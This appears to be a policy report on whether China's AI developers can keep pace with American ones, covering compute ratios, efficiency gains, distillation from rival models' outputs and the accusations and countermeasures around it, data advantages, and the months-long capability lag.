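Efficiency gains can still shorten the time a laboratory with fewer chips needs to match its rival's current model. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a laboratory with a tenth of the compute, and equally early access to new methods, would need one year. At the ends of Ho's range, it would need about seven months with 50-fold annual progress and more than three years with twofold progress. The rival will have a better model by then, so the laboratory will remain behind by the same amount of time. *DeepSeek-V4* puts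 its own model three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. A delay that short would be consistent with very fast progress, a smaller gap in compute, or some help from the outputs of stronger models.

The remaining gap is largest where a model needs broad or expert knowledge. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which includes difficult scientific tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 31.2, compared with 51.8 for Opus 5. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributed its model's narrower world knowledge to using less training compute than proprietary rivals, and DeepSeek planned to fix this with more pre-training compute. Its next flagship, V4-Pro, used more than three times as much as V3 is estimated to have used.

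## Does training on a rival's model outputs make up for fewer chips?

American officials say one way Chinese developers stay close to the frontier with far fewer chips is by training their models on the answers of American ones, a practice known as distillation. It saves computing power, perhaps several-fold, though the evidence is thin. It also replaces expensive human experts, but a developer still needs its own chips for reinforcement learning and for serving users.

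### What the stronger model provides

Distillation originally meant training a weaker model, the student, to match the probabilities that a stronger model, the teacher, assigns to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to a model don't reveal those probabilities, so outsiders train on the model's answers instead. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI therefore describes today's practice as a use of synthetic data.

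*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists four ways developers can use a "teacher" model to train a "student" model. They can have the teacher invent tasks and solve them. They can ask for its step-by-step reasoning, so that the student learns to imitate its method as well as its answers. They can have it remove errors and duplicates from data they already own. They can also use it to grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

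Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query. The American company's chips produce the answer once, and the Chinese team can then train on it as often as it likes.

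A teacher model's answers are valuable because of the compute and human expertise that went into training it. Generating the answers takes much less compute and accounts for very little of the saving. If the teacher used 100 billion parameters per token (a made-up figure, because the leading American companies don't publish theirs), generating 400 billion tokens would take about 8 × 10²² FLOP, or 4 percent of K2-Horizon's pre-training.

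### Permitted and forbidden teachers

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells business customers tools for distilling its models. DeepSeek's use of specialist models to train a general one, described earlier, is also distillation within one company.

Developers can also learn, as the K2 Team did, from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American start-up Thinking Machines used text from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid most such uses of their models, so an American start-up may face fewer legal obstacles to learning from a Chinese model than from an American one.

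The dispute is about distillation that breaks a provider's terms. Distillation itself isn't illegal. Lambert notes that American academics and small developers once worried about these terms too, but the companies never took action against them. CNAS calls distillation "adversarial" only when access is unauthorised and the resulting model is for a foreign adversary or a developer under that adversary's jurisdiction. An American company that broke the same terms would not meet that definition.

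### The accusations

OpenAI told members of Congress on 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Google reported that a single campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract its model's reasoning. On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models.

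| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | 130 to 325 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use | 34 to 85 billion |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewording of politically sensitive answers | 1.5 to 4 billion |

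The counts come from Anthropic, and Lambert guessed the number of tokens per exchange. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

These are large amounts of text for fine-tuning. The total is about the size of the K2 Team's whole fine-tuning set of 330 billion tokens. CNAS writes that even a third of the total would be orders of magnitude larger than the 6.4 billion tokens used to fine-tune DeepSeek-R1. This is an overstatement, since a third would be roughly 8 to 20 times as large. The total was also split very unevenly, and DeepSeek's share was smaller than the R1 set.

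The US government went further on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published an advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said it made development much faster and cheaper.

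The advisory doesn't quantify either saving, and some of its details are hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models whose outputs DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, months before either existed. They could only have helped with later versions. The agencies also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But at $15 per million tokens, even ten billion tokens would cost $150,000. The $5.6 million mainly leaves out what American companies spent building the models DeepSeek learned from, and what DeepSeek spent on its own research.

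### The replies from China

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless the next day. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Chinese officials had taken a softer line in July, at talks with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu. According to the Reuters investigation in AsiaOne, they defended distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

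The ministry is right about the technique, but that doesn't address the complaint about fraudulent accounts. The complaint also doesn't show how much the answers helped. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

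*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post from inside the AI company Zyphra, which also trains on other models' outputs, compares the practice to American laboratories distilling from people. These laboratories pay firms such as Scale and Mercor to have mathematicians, doctors and bankers write out solutions. Chinese laboratories use models because they are much cheaper. At $15 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost at most $6 million. The same money would buy only 3,000 to 30,000 expert-written tasks at the prices that Barber and Denain collected. A model's answer is not the same product as a task with a checker, but the price difference is big enough to explain the preference.

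Distillation is like hiring experts, except that the experts agree to sell their work and the American companies don't. A developer who loses access to Claude could hire experts instead, so part of what distillation saves is money and time rather than chips.

### How much compute does it save?

Nobody has directly measured the effect of training on a rival's model outputs. CNAS explains that measuring it would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and would also require data that neither side is likely to share.

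CNAS infers that distillation must bring a large benefit, because well-run firms in a fierce market wouldn't otherwise do it. But if the rival model's answers cost a few million dollars, a modest benefit would be reason enough. CNAS also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". His remark is better evidence that distillation is common than that it is decisive.

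The most careful attempt at an estimate is Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which asks whether a laboratory can compete with rivals that have ten times its compute. It draws on three rough comparisons:

- DeepSeek used answers from R1 to train smaller Qwen2.5 models, which then matched models with several times as much pre-training compute on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the saving was a factor of a hundred or more.
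- The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its recipe, so six is an upper limit.
- OpenAI's mini models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from. Even so, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

Epoch AI concludes that distillation could bring several-fold savings across a broad range of skills, though probably less than tenfold, and calls its own evidence shoddy. The three comparisons also use different measures: compute, tokens and parameters.

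Distillation improves small models unevenly. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, trained on R1's outputs, reached 95 percent of R1's score on MATH but only 69 percent of its score on GPQA. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8 percent on GPQA, where guessing gets about 25 percent. Distillation passes on a way of solving problems more easily than broad knowledge, which a small model has too little room to store. DeepSeek's recent models show a similar pattern, matching American models on some coding tests but lagging on tasks that need expert knowledge.

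Unlike most of the efficiency gains in the previous section, distillation helps the follower much more than the leader. If a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute uses distillation to cut the compute it needs by a factor of four, the effective gap shrinks from tenfold to 2.5-fold. The leader can't get the same reduction because it has no stronger rival to copy, although it can train on the outputs of its own unreleased models.

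The saving should shrink as the student approaches the teacher, since there is less left to copy. But a student can sometimes overtake its teacher. Lambert points out that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus checkpoints into it. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote in a 23 April memorandum that distilled models don't match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true a few months earlier but no longer always holds, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

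The experts also disagree about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. The three security agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have had any effect. The agencies may have evidence they can't publish, but their advisory doesn't settle the matter. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Researchers who build open training sets have found it hard to switch to the newest models, and a smaller model sometimes works better.

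### Does a steady lag point to copying?

Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute infers from timing that distillation is important. In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, Mahmood (2026) writes that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025. He thinks independent innovation explains this gap less well than a repeating cycle in which a Chinese developer copies each new American model and releases its own version a few months later.

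MiniMax's sudden switch to a new Claude model shows that such cycles exist. But a steady lag would also appear without any copying. Suppose a Chinese laboratory always has a tenth of its rival's compute and learns of new methods at the same time. It then trails by however long the leader took to grow tenfold:

lag in years = log(gap in effective compute) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

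In the earlier figures, pre-training compute grows about fourfold a year and efficiency about tenfold, so effective compute grows 40-fold. The lag is then log 10 ÷ log 40 = 0.62 years, or seven and a half months. With Ho's range for efficiency, 2 to 50 times a year, the lag is between 5 and 13 months. The previous section's estimate of one year was for a laboratory whose supply of chips doesn't grow. Epoch AI puts the actual average since 2023 at seven months.

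If distillation cut the effective gap to 2.5, the same formula would give a lag of three months, or two to five across Ho's range. That is closer to Epoch AI's figures, in which the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The growth rates are too uncertain to show which account is right. But a lag of several months isn't evidence of copying, because we would expect about the same lag without copying.

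The lag has also been unsteady, ranging from 4 to 14 months. Part of that variation is noise. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that laboratories release models only every few weeks or months, so the measured gap jumps whenever one side releases one.

Methods can also spread without anyone copying outputs, and sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough for others to do it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. After OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories produced their own within months. Chan treats distillation as one of several ways Chinese laboratories cope with scarce compute, alongside their work on efficiency.

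Mahmood also points out that DeepSeek's model often introduced itself as ChatGPT. Lambert plausibly explains that a student model trained to predict a teacher model's text picks up the teacher's habits, including its name. But the web is full of ChatGPT's text, so a model can learn this without deliberate distillation. Even when the text comes from a distillation campaign, the slip is little evidence of how much the model gained from it.

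Models that outsiders can't use would provide a better test. If an American company demonstrated a new ability in such a model, Chinese developers would have no outputs to copy. If they still matched the ability after the usual few months, copying could hardly be the main reason they keep up. If they fell much further behind than usual, Mahmood's explanation would look stronger.

### What a distiller still has to do itself

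A rival model's outputs can't replace the attempts a model makes itself during reinforcement learning. Lambert says generating these attempts takes most of the compute in this stage, though in Xiaomi's figures it took a little under half. A rival's model could take over only the grading, which was about an eighth of Xiaomi's compute for the stage, and Lambert thinks the strongest models are too expensive even for that.

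Distillation can still reduce the computing power that reinforcement learning needs by giving the student a better start. In the earlier example, a model that solves a task once in a hundred tries needed 128 attempts for a 72 percent chance of at least one success. If a few of the teacher's solutions raise its success rate to one in ten, 16 attempts, an eighth as many, give it an 81 percent chance.

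*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* accepts that distilled examples help at the start but says that getting a model's first successes is rarely the main obstacle. Developers struggle more to build varied environments and reliable checkers, which they have to do themselves. DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero that a model can learn to reason without any examples, though less efficiently. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as laboratories spend more on reinforcement learning. He thinks it is most useful when a developer enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

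A developer also needs chips, owned or rented, to answer its users' questions. Serving twice as many users with the same model takes about twice the chips, however the developer got its training data. A smaller student model takes less compute per answer, which is one reason the Chinese government encourages distillation for use in factories. According to the Reuters investigation, official documents recommend the technique but don't tell companies to use American models.

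Training on a rival model's answers does take chips, as Anthropic points out, but not many. By the six-operations rule, training a model the size of K2-Horizon on 400 billion tokens for one pass takes about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than 3 percent of the compute used to pre-train K2-Horizon. Chip controls restrict distillation itself much less than they restrict what a Chinese developer can do before and after it.

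### Measures against distillation

American companies have acted first. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China and has built software to detect suspicious patterns of use. It is also working on ways to make answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. Many American developers hide their models' reasoning. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic share information about campaigns through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

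Each company sees only part of the traffic because customers can use the same model through its developer or through a cloud provider. Amazon, for example, promises not to show users' requests to the developers of the models it hosts. CNAS adds that companies hesitate to share more information because they are unsure what antitrust and privacy law allow, and it asks the government for guidance. The three security agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, but a customer wrongly suspected will get worse answers without knowing why.

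The surest defence against distillation is to keep the best models private, but that means losing sales. Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also sees a technological solution.

The government has mostly offered warnings and help. In his April memorandum, Kratsios promised to share intelligence with companies, help them coordinate and work with them on best practices. A Lawfare commentary doubted that the plan would worry Chinese laboratories. The September advisory contains recommendations for American companies but no penalties for Chinese ones.

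A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would go further by having the government identify, punish and deter unauthorised distillation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously on 22 April 2026, but it had not become law when CNAS published its report in June. If it doesn't become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

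Existing export law is poorly suited to stopping distillation because the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat a model's answers as a controlled good. The department can put foreign companies on its Entity List, which means American suppliers need a licence to sell them controlled goods, but a listing might not stop an American company from providing them with answers from a model. CNAS therefore wants the president to declare a national emergency, which would let him ban such services to named companies and, if that failed, cut those companies off from the American financial system. By July, Trump officials had threatened sanctions over distillation. China's commerce ministry has promised countermeasures if the United States acts on such threats.

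Lambert thinks distillation is much harder to stop than shipments of chips, because anyone who sells access to a model also sells its answers. Chinese developers can also learn from each other. Once one of them has trained a model on the outputs of American models and published it, the rest can use it as a teacher without breaking anyone's terms of use. New restrictions can protect future American models but can't undo the distillation that has already happened.

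Even a complete cutoff might not have a lasting effect. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories and milder for large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi, which have their own video and device data. It expects Chinese suppliers of expert data to fill the gap once there is demand. CNAS sees that industry's current weakness as a sign that Chinese developers depend on distillation. Both could be right, because companies have little reason to pay experts while a cheaper source is available.

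## Who leads in computing power, and who leads in data?

The United States has roughly seven to eleven times as much AI computing power as China, depending on how it is measured. Neither country clearly leads in data overall. American companies reach more users worldwide and can afford more expert work, while Chinese companies have a large home market that foreign companies barely reach. Both train on much the same public web. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about six to nine months. A tenfold gap in computing power could explain that lag on its own, but the lag is also consistent with China having either an advantage or a disadvantage in data.

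### Counting the chips

Pilz and Khan (2026), in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, project that the five largest American developers will average about ten times the compute of their five Chinese counterparts, with an 80 percent interval of 6 to 18 times. In their comparison of the two countries as wholes, the United States has about 11 times as much compute as China when chips are counted by location, and 8.1 times as much when they are counted by the home country of the companies using them.

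The ratio by user is lower because Chinese companies rent chips abroad. A Chinese developer that trains a model in a Malaysian data centre adds to Malaysia's total in a count by location and to China's in a count by user. If American companies used all the chips in the United States and no others, Chinese companies would have to rent 36 percent as much compute abroad as China has at home, since 11 ÷ 1.36 = 8.1. American companies also use foreign data centres, so the true figure is probably above 36 percent.

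Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a somewhat lower ratio, with 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch's analysts work from customs records, which is possible because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) adds that the American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, so a forecast should use a higher ratio than the total since 2022. China has 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of the computing power, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

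Two other estimates from late 2026 fall in the same range. Dan Wang gives a ratio of roughly seven in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates a ratio of nine between the two countries, but only about 3.5 between a leading American laboratory and its Chinese counterpart.

| Estimate | What it compares | American compute as a multiple of Chinese |
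|---|---|---|
| Pilz and Khan | Chips located in each country | 11 |
| Pilz and Khan | Chips used by each country's companies | 8.1 |
| Pilz and Khan | Five largest developers on each side, on average | 10 (6 to 18) |
| Parrack | Whole countries | 9 |
| Parrack | One leading laboratory on each side | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | Compute that has gone to each country since 2022 | 7 |
| Hoover Institution | Whole countries | 7 |

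### How solid is the ratio?

China's total computing power is hard to estimate because some of its chips are smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's total, which implies that China has the equivalent of about 1.3 million H100s from other sources. Adding the smuggled chips would bring the total to about 1.6 million with the low estimate, 2 million with the median and 2.9 million with the high estimate.

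These figures leave out chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, which Epoch AI says was generally legal under American rules when it made the estimate. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post figure that foreign clouds give China the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million is half of China's estimated stock at the end of 2025 and a smaller share of its current stock, which roughly agrees with the 36 percent implied by Pilz and Khan.

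The size of the gap also depends on the unit of measurement. "H100 equivalents" compare chips by how much arithmetic they can do, which suits training, but running a finished model depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with fast memory but only about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100 equivalents, although the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running models for users. Counting each H20 as a full H100 would add almost 1.3 million to China's 2 million. A fair count would also credit newer American chips for their faster memory, but the gap in capacity to run models is probably smaller than the table suggests.

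China is much closer to the United States in buildings and electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, against 56 in the United States at the end of 2026. The United States therefore has only about 2.3 times as much, though many of these buildings run ordinary software, and other published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15.

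Huawei's data-centre campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is probably one of the largest AI sites in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to measure the cooling equipment on the roofs and work out how much power the computers inside could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, 286 megawatts in all, and three seemed to be running. Combining this with Huawei's sales, they estimated that the buildings hold about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. A 910C does about three-quarters of the work of an H100, so the site has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has 14 times as much computing power, the equivalent of over 1.1 million H100s, which is more than half of what all of China had at the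 end of 2025.

Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed, according to Epoch AI. But it makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and each is slower. Somala and Bye (2026) multiply these two shortfalls in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* and find that Huawei will produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028 that figure could fall to around 1 percent if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Unless China imports, smuggles or rents much more computing power, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power is more likely to grow than to shrink.

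### Countries don't train models

Training a single model depends less on a country's total compute than on how much one developer can bring together. In 2025, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put the American lead over China at fivefold. It estimated that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. In its scenario, China commits two-thirds of its 15 percent share to one national project, which would then have as much compute as a large American company.

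A single training run also needs only a small share of a country's computing power. Suppose China set aside 100,000 H100 equivalents, a twentieth of its stock at the end of 2025, and ran them at 40 percent of their peak speed. They would perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which these chips would perform in about 19 days. A mixture of smuggled and domestic chips would make this harder, but the calculation supports the argument in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that export controls affect individual training runs less than the whole ecosystem. China's shortage should do more to limit how many experiments its laboratories can run and how many customers they can serve.

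Parrack roughly estimates that 3.5 times the compute might make research only 1.9 times as fast, because experiments don't run perfectly in parallel. That means research speed grows with about the square root of compute, so the tenfold lead that Pilz and Khan project would make research about 3.2 times as fast. He estimates that deployment grows in proportion to compute, so with models of equal quality, nine times the compute runs about nine times as many AI workers.

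A lead in chips may also give a country a lead in research talent. Wang writes that American laboratories attract researchers from China partly because they offer more compute.

### Why there is no such ratio for data

Shares of the world's data don't add up to 100 percent as shares of its chips do, because many developers can hold the same data, while each chip is in one place. There is also no common unit for valuing data, and even with one, outsiders couldn't total the collections that developers keep secret. It makes more sense to compare one kind of data at a time and ask whether the other side can get it too.

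Public text contains far more English than Chinese. In the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies much of the web and gives the result away, somewhat over 40 percent of pages are in English and about 5 percent are in Chinese. This gives American developers little advantage, since DeepSeek can download the same archive as OpenAI. Developers in either country who want a lot of text will train largely on English, and Chinese text is scarcer for both.

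The open web has less Chinese text than the number of people writing Chinese would suggest. Much of what they write is inside apps such as WeChat and Xiaohongshu, where outside crawlers can reach little of it. The companies that own these apps have text that neither American developers nor other Chinese developers can copy. Censors also delete posts, and some site owners take down old material before anyone complains. The New York Times reported in 2024 that the number of Chinese websites had fallen from 5.3 million in 2017 to 3.9 million in 2023. Deletion probably harms a model's knowledge of Chinese history and politics most, and has little effect on its mathematics or programming.

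Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and a founder of the AI company Z.ai, has complained that good Chinese data is "fragmented and scattered". Chinese officials are more positive, saying that Chinese text makes up 60 to 80 percent of the training data in most domestic models.

That claim is hard to reconcile with the data on large models. DeepSeek-V4 trained on up to 33 trillion tokens, so a 60 percent Chinese share would be about 20 trillion. If Chinese makes up a twentieth of the 300 trillion tokens of usable public text that Epoch AI estimated, only 15 trillion tokens of public Chinese text exist. A developer could make up the difference with private text, translations or synthetic data. But in 2024 DeepSeek reported that its V2 training set had about 12 percent more Chinese tokens than English ones, which puts the Chinese share at no more than 53 percent. The official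 figure may be right for smaller models, of which China has many. Even then, a high share of Chinese text doesn't show that the text is good or plentiful.

American companies collect private platform data from more of the world than Chinese companies do. People in most of the world write, search and upload videos on services owned by Google, Meta and Microsoft, while most Chinese platforms serve mainly China. ByteDance's TikTok is the big exception. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds et al., 2026) rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in digital applications and services, and China as dominant in connected devices. A company isn't always allowed to train on data from a platform it owns, and privacy and copyright law differ between countries.

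Video generation may be one area where platform data has helped a Chinese company take the lead. Everlyn and colleagues call ByteDance's Seedance the state of the art, and ByteDance runs two of the world's largest video apps. ByteDance also spends heavily on chips, so Seedance's success doesn't prove that the data was responsible. Still, it suggests that a rich company with the right video data can succeed despite a national chip shortage.

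The United States seems to be ahead in expert demonstrations and practice tasks, since the Chinese industry that supplies them is still weak, as CNAS noted. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list training environments bought from American suppliers as one source of Chinese progress. The American lead comes mostly from money, since China has enough engineers to hire. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. Chinese firms can also make up some of the shortage by generating tasks automatically, as DeepSeek did.

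American companies collect conversations from users in most of the world outside China, while Chinese developers have their home market largely to themselves. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. ByteDance's Doubao, the most popular Chinese assistant, has 345 million monthly users. The most useful records probably come from paid work, such as a programmer correcting an agent's code. The difference in revenue suggests that American companies have a large lead in these records, at least where customers let the developer train on their data. Serving those customers takes chips, so a lead in compute produces a lead in this kind of data more directly than in any other kind compared here.

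### How far apart are the models?

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months on this index.

Other figures from 2026 are close to that average. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well on cybersecurity in October as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, November 2026) warns of a delay of up to nine months as export controls and measures against distillation take effect.

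Testing conditions may explain some of the disagreement about the exact number. The online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* concerns a May 2026 evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. One participant took the results to mean that DeepSeek had tuned its model well for public tests but that the model did worse on unfamiliar ones. They also offered a less charitable reading, that American models do best on tests only the American government can run.

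Reports that the gap between American and Chinese AI models has nearly closed usually give it in percent. Caixin Global (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the two countries' best models 2.7 percent apart in April. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, called a gap of around 3 percent the lowest on record. That can't be right if it used Stanford's measure, because the April gap was smaller.

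When DeepSeek-V3.2 came out on 1 December 2025, it scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index, 6 percent below the 154.0 of the best American model, Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's o4-mini had reached 144.9 in mid-April, so DeepSeek was seven and a half months behind. The delay in months is more informative than the percentage, which depends on where the scale starts. But the delay is imprecise, because the uncertainty in DeepSeek's score runs from 141.0 to 147.2. American models had passed the lower mark about ten months earlier and the upper mark about five months earlier.

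The size of the gap also depends on how it is defined. According to scaling01, one can date it from the next American model above the Chinese one, from the next one below it, or from smooth curves fitted to both countries' models, the method scaling01 prefers.

### Ten times the chips, seven months ahead

A lag of only seven months is consistent with a tenfold gap in compute. With effective compute growing 40-fold a year, the formula in the previous section gave a lag of seven and a half months for a gap of that size. For the 6- to 18-fold interval that Pilz and Khan give, the predicted lag is between six and nine and a half months, almost exactly the range Wang reports.

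The match is less impressive than it looks, because the growth rate of effective compute is poorly known. With Ho's range for progress in efficiency, it could be anywhere from 8-fold to 200-fold a year. The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the gap in effective compute from a seven-month delay, and from that how well Chinese developers use the compute they have.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Effective gap implied by a seven-month delay | What a Chinese developer with a tenth of the chips gets from each |
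|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 3.4 times | About 3 times as much as its American rival |
| 40-fold | 8.6 times | 1.2 times as much |
| 200-fold | 22 times | Less than half as much |

The measured delay is consistent with both the first and last rows. In the first row, better data, better methods and copying together make up for most of China's shortage of chips. In the last row, Chinese developers are worse off than the chip shortage alone would make them, perhaps because they lack good data or because their chips are harder to use.

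Individual models fit a simple rule even less well. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 3 with almost 90 times the compute of DeepSeek-R1, which was released a month earlier, yet Grok 3 scored slightly lower. DeepSeek had trained R1 to reason before answering, while the version of Grok 3 in the index did not reason first.

Several explanations therefore remain open, and more than one may be true:

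- Chinese laboratories follow the same path with fewer chips and simply reach each point later.
- They have better data or methods than their rivals, which offsets part of the shortage.
- Their own data is worse, but American models' answers, practice environments and smuggled chips make up for it.
- They spend more of their compute on improving models, while American companies spend more of theirs on serving customers.
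- The American lead is larger than public tests show. Parrack notes that OpenAI has cancelled a release, and a model that stays inside a laboratory doesn't count in the public comparison.

To separate some of these possibilities, Tilmanr and Schaeffer ask what would happen to the gap if American laboratories slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, including through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If the homegrown part is large, Chinese models would catch up and keep improving at about the same pace. If most of the progress comes from American models, it would slow as Chinese developers ran out of better models to learn from.

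## Does AI use in factories, robots and vehicles create a separate competition for data?

AI use in the physical world creates a separate competition for data in some industries, but not across all manufacturing. Carmakers and companies that do very precise assembly can collect data that rivals can't easily collect, buy or simulate. Most other factory data is too repetitive to improve models used elsewhere, and robot developers can collect more varied data without owning a factory. Even exclusive data may take a lot of computing power to use fully, especially in driving.

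### The argument of *Two Loops*

Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that China has a route to AI leadership that American chip controls hardly touch. The argument runs as follows:

1. Chinese developers publish their models' parameters, so a factory can adapt a good model instead of training one. Developers have already uploaded more than 100,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to Hugging Face.
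2. Factories mostly need small models that do one job. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who put the cost of small models at a tenth to a thirtieth of that of frontier ones.
3. Factories that use these models record data that nobody could scrape from the web or generate with a model.
4. Training on this data improves the models. Factories then use them for harder jobs, which produce richer data.
5. Small models don't need the most advanced chips, so controls on those chips don't stop the cycle.

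In the first loop, developers build on each other's published models. Small models connect this digital loop to a second, physical one that runs through factories, warehouses and robots.

Luong's main example is a factory in Guangdong that used high-definition camera footage to improve its quality inspection. Equipment repair rates fell by 20 percent, which saved more than a million yuan ($140,000) a year. A team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory built a robot-control model, InternVLA-M1, on a Qwen model with three billion parameters.

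JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) also expects wider use of models to produce data for the next ones.

### Few chips in the factory, many upstream

The claim about chips is right for a single factory. Fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the six-operations rule. One Nvidia H100 running at 40 percent of peak speed would finish in about 29 hours. Export controls are unlikely to deny a manufacturer that much computing power.

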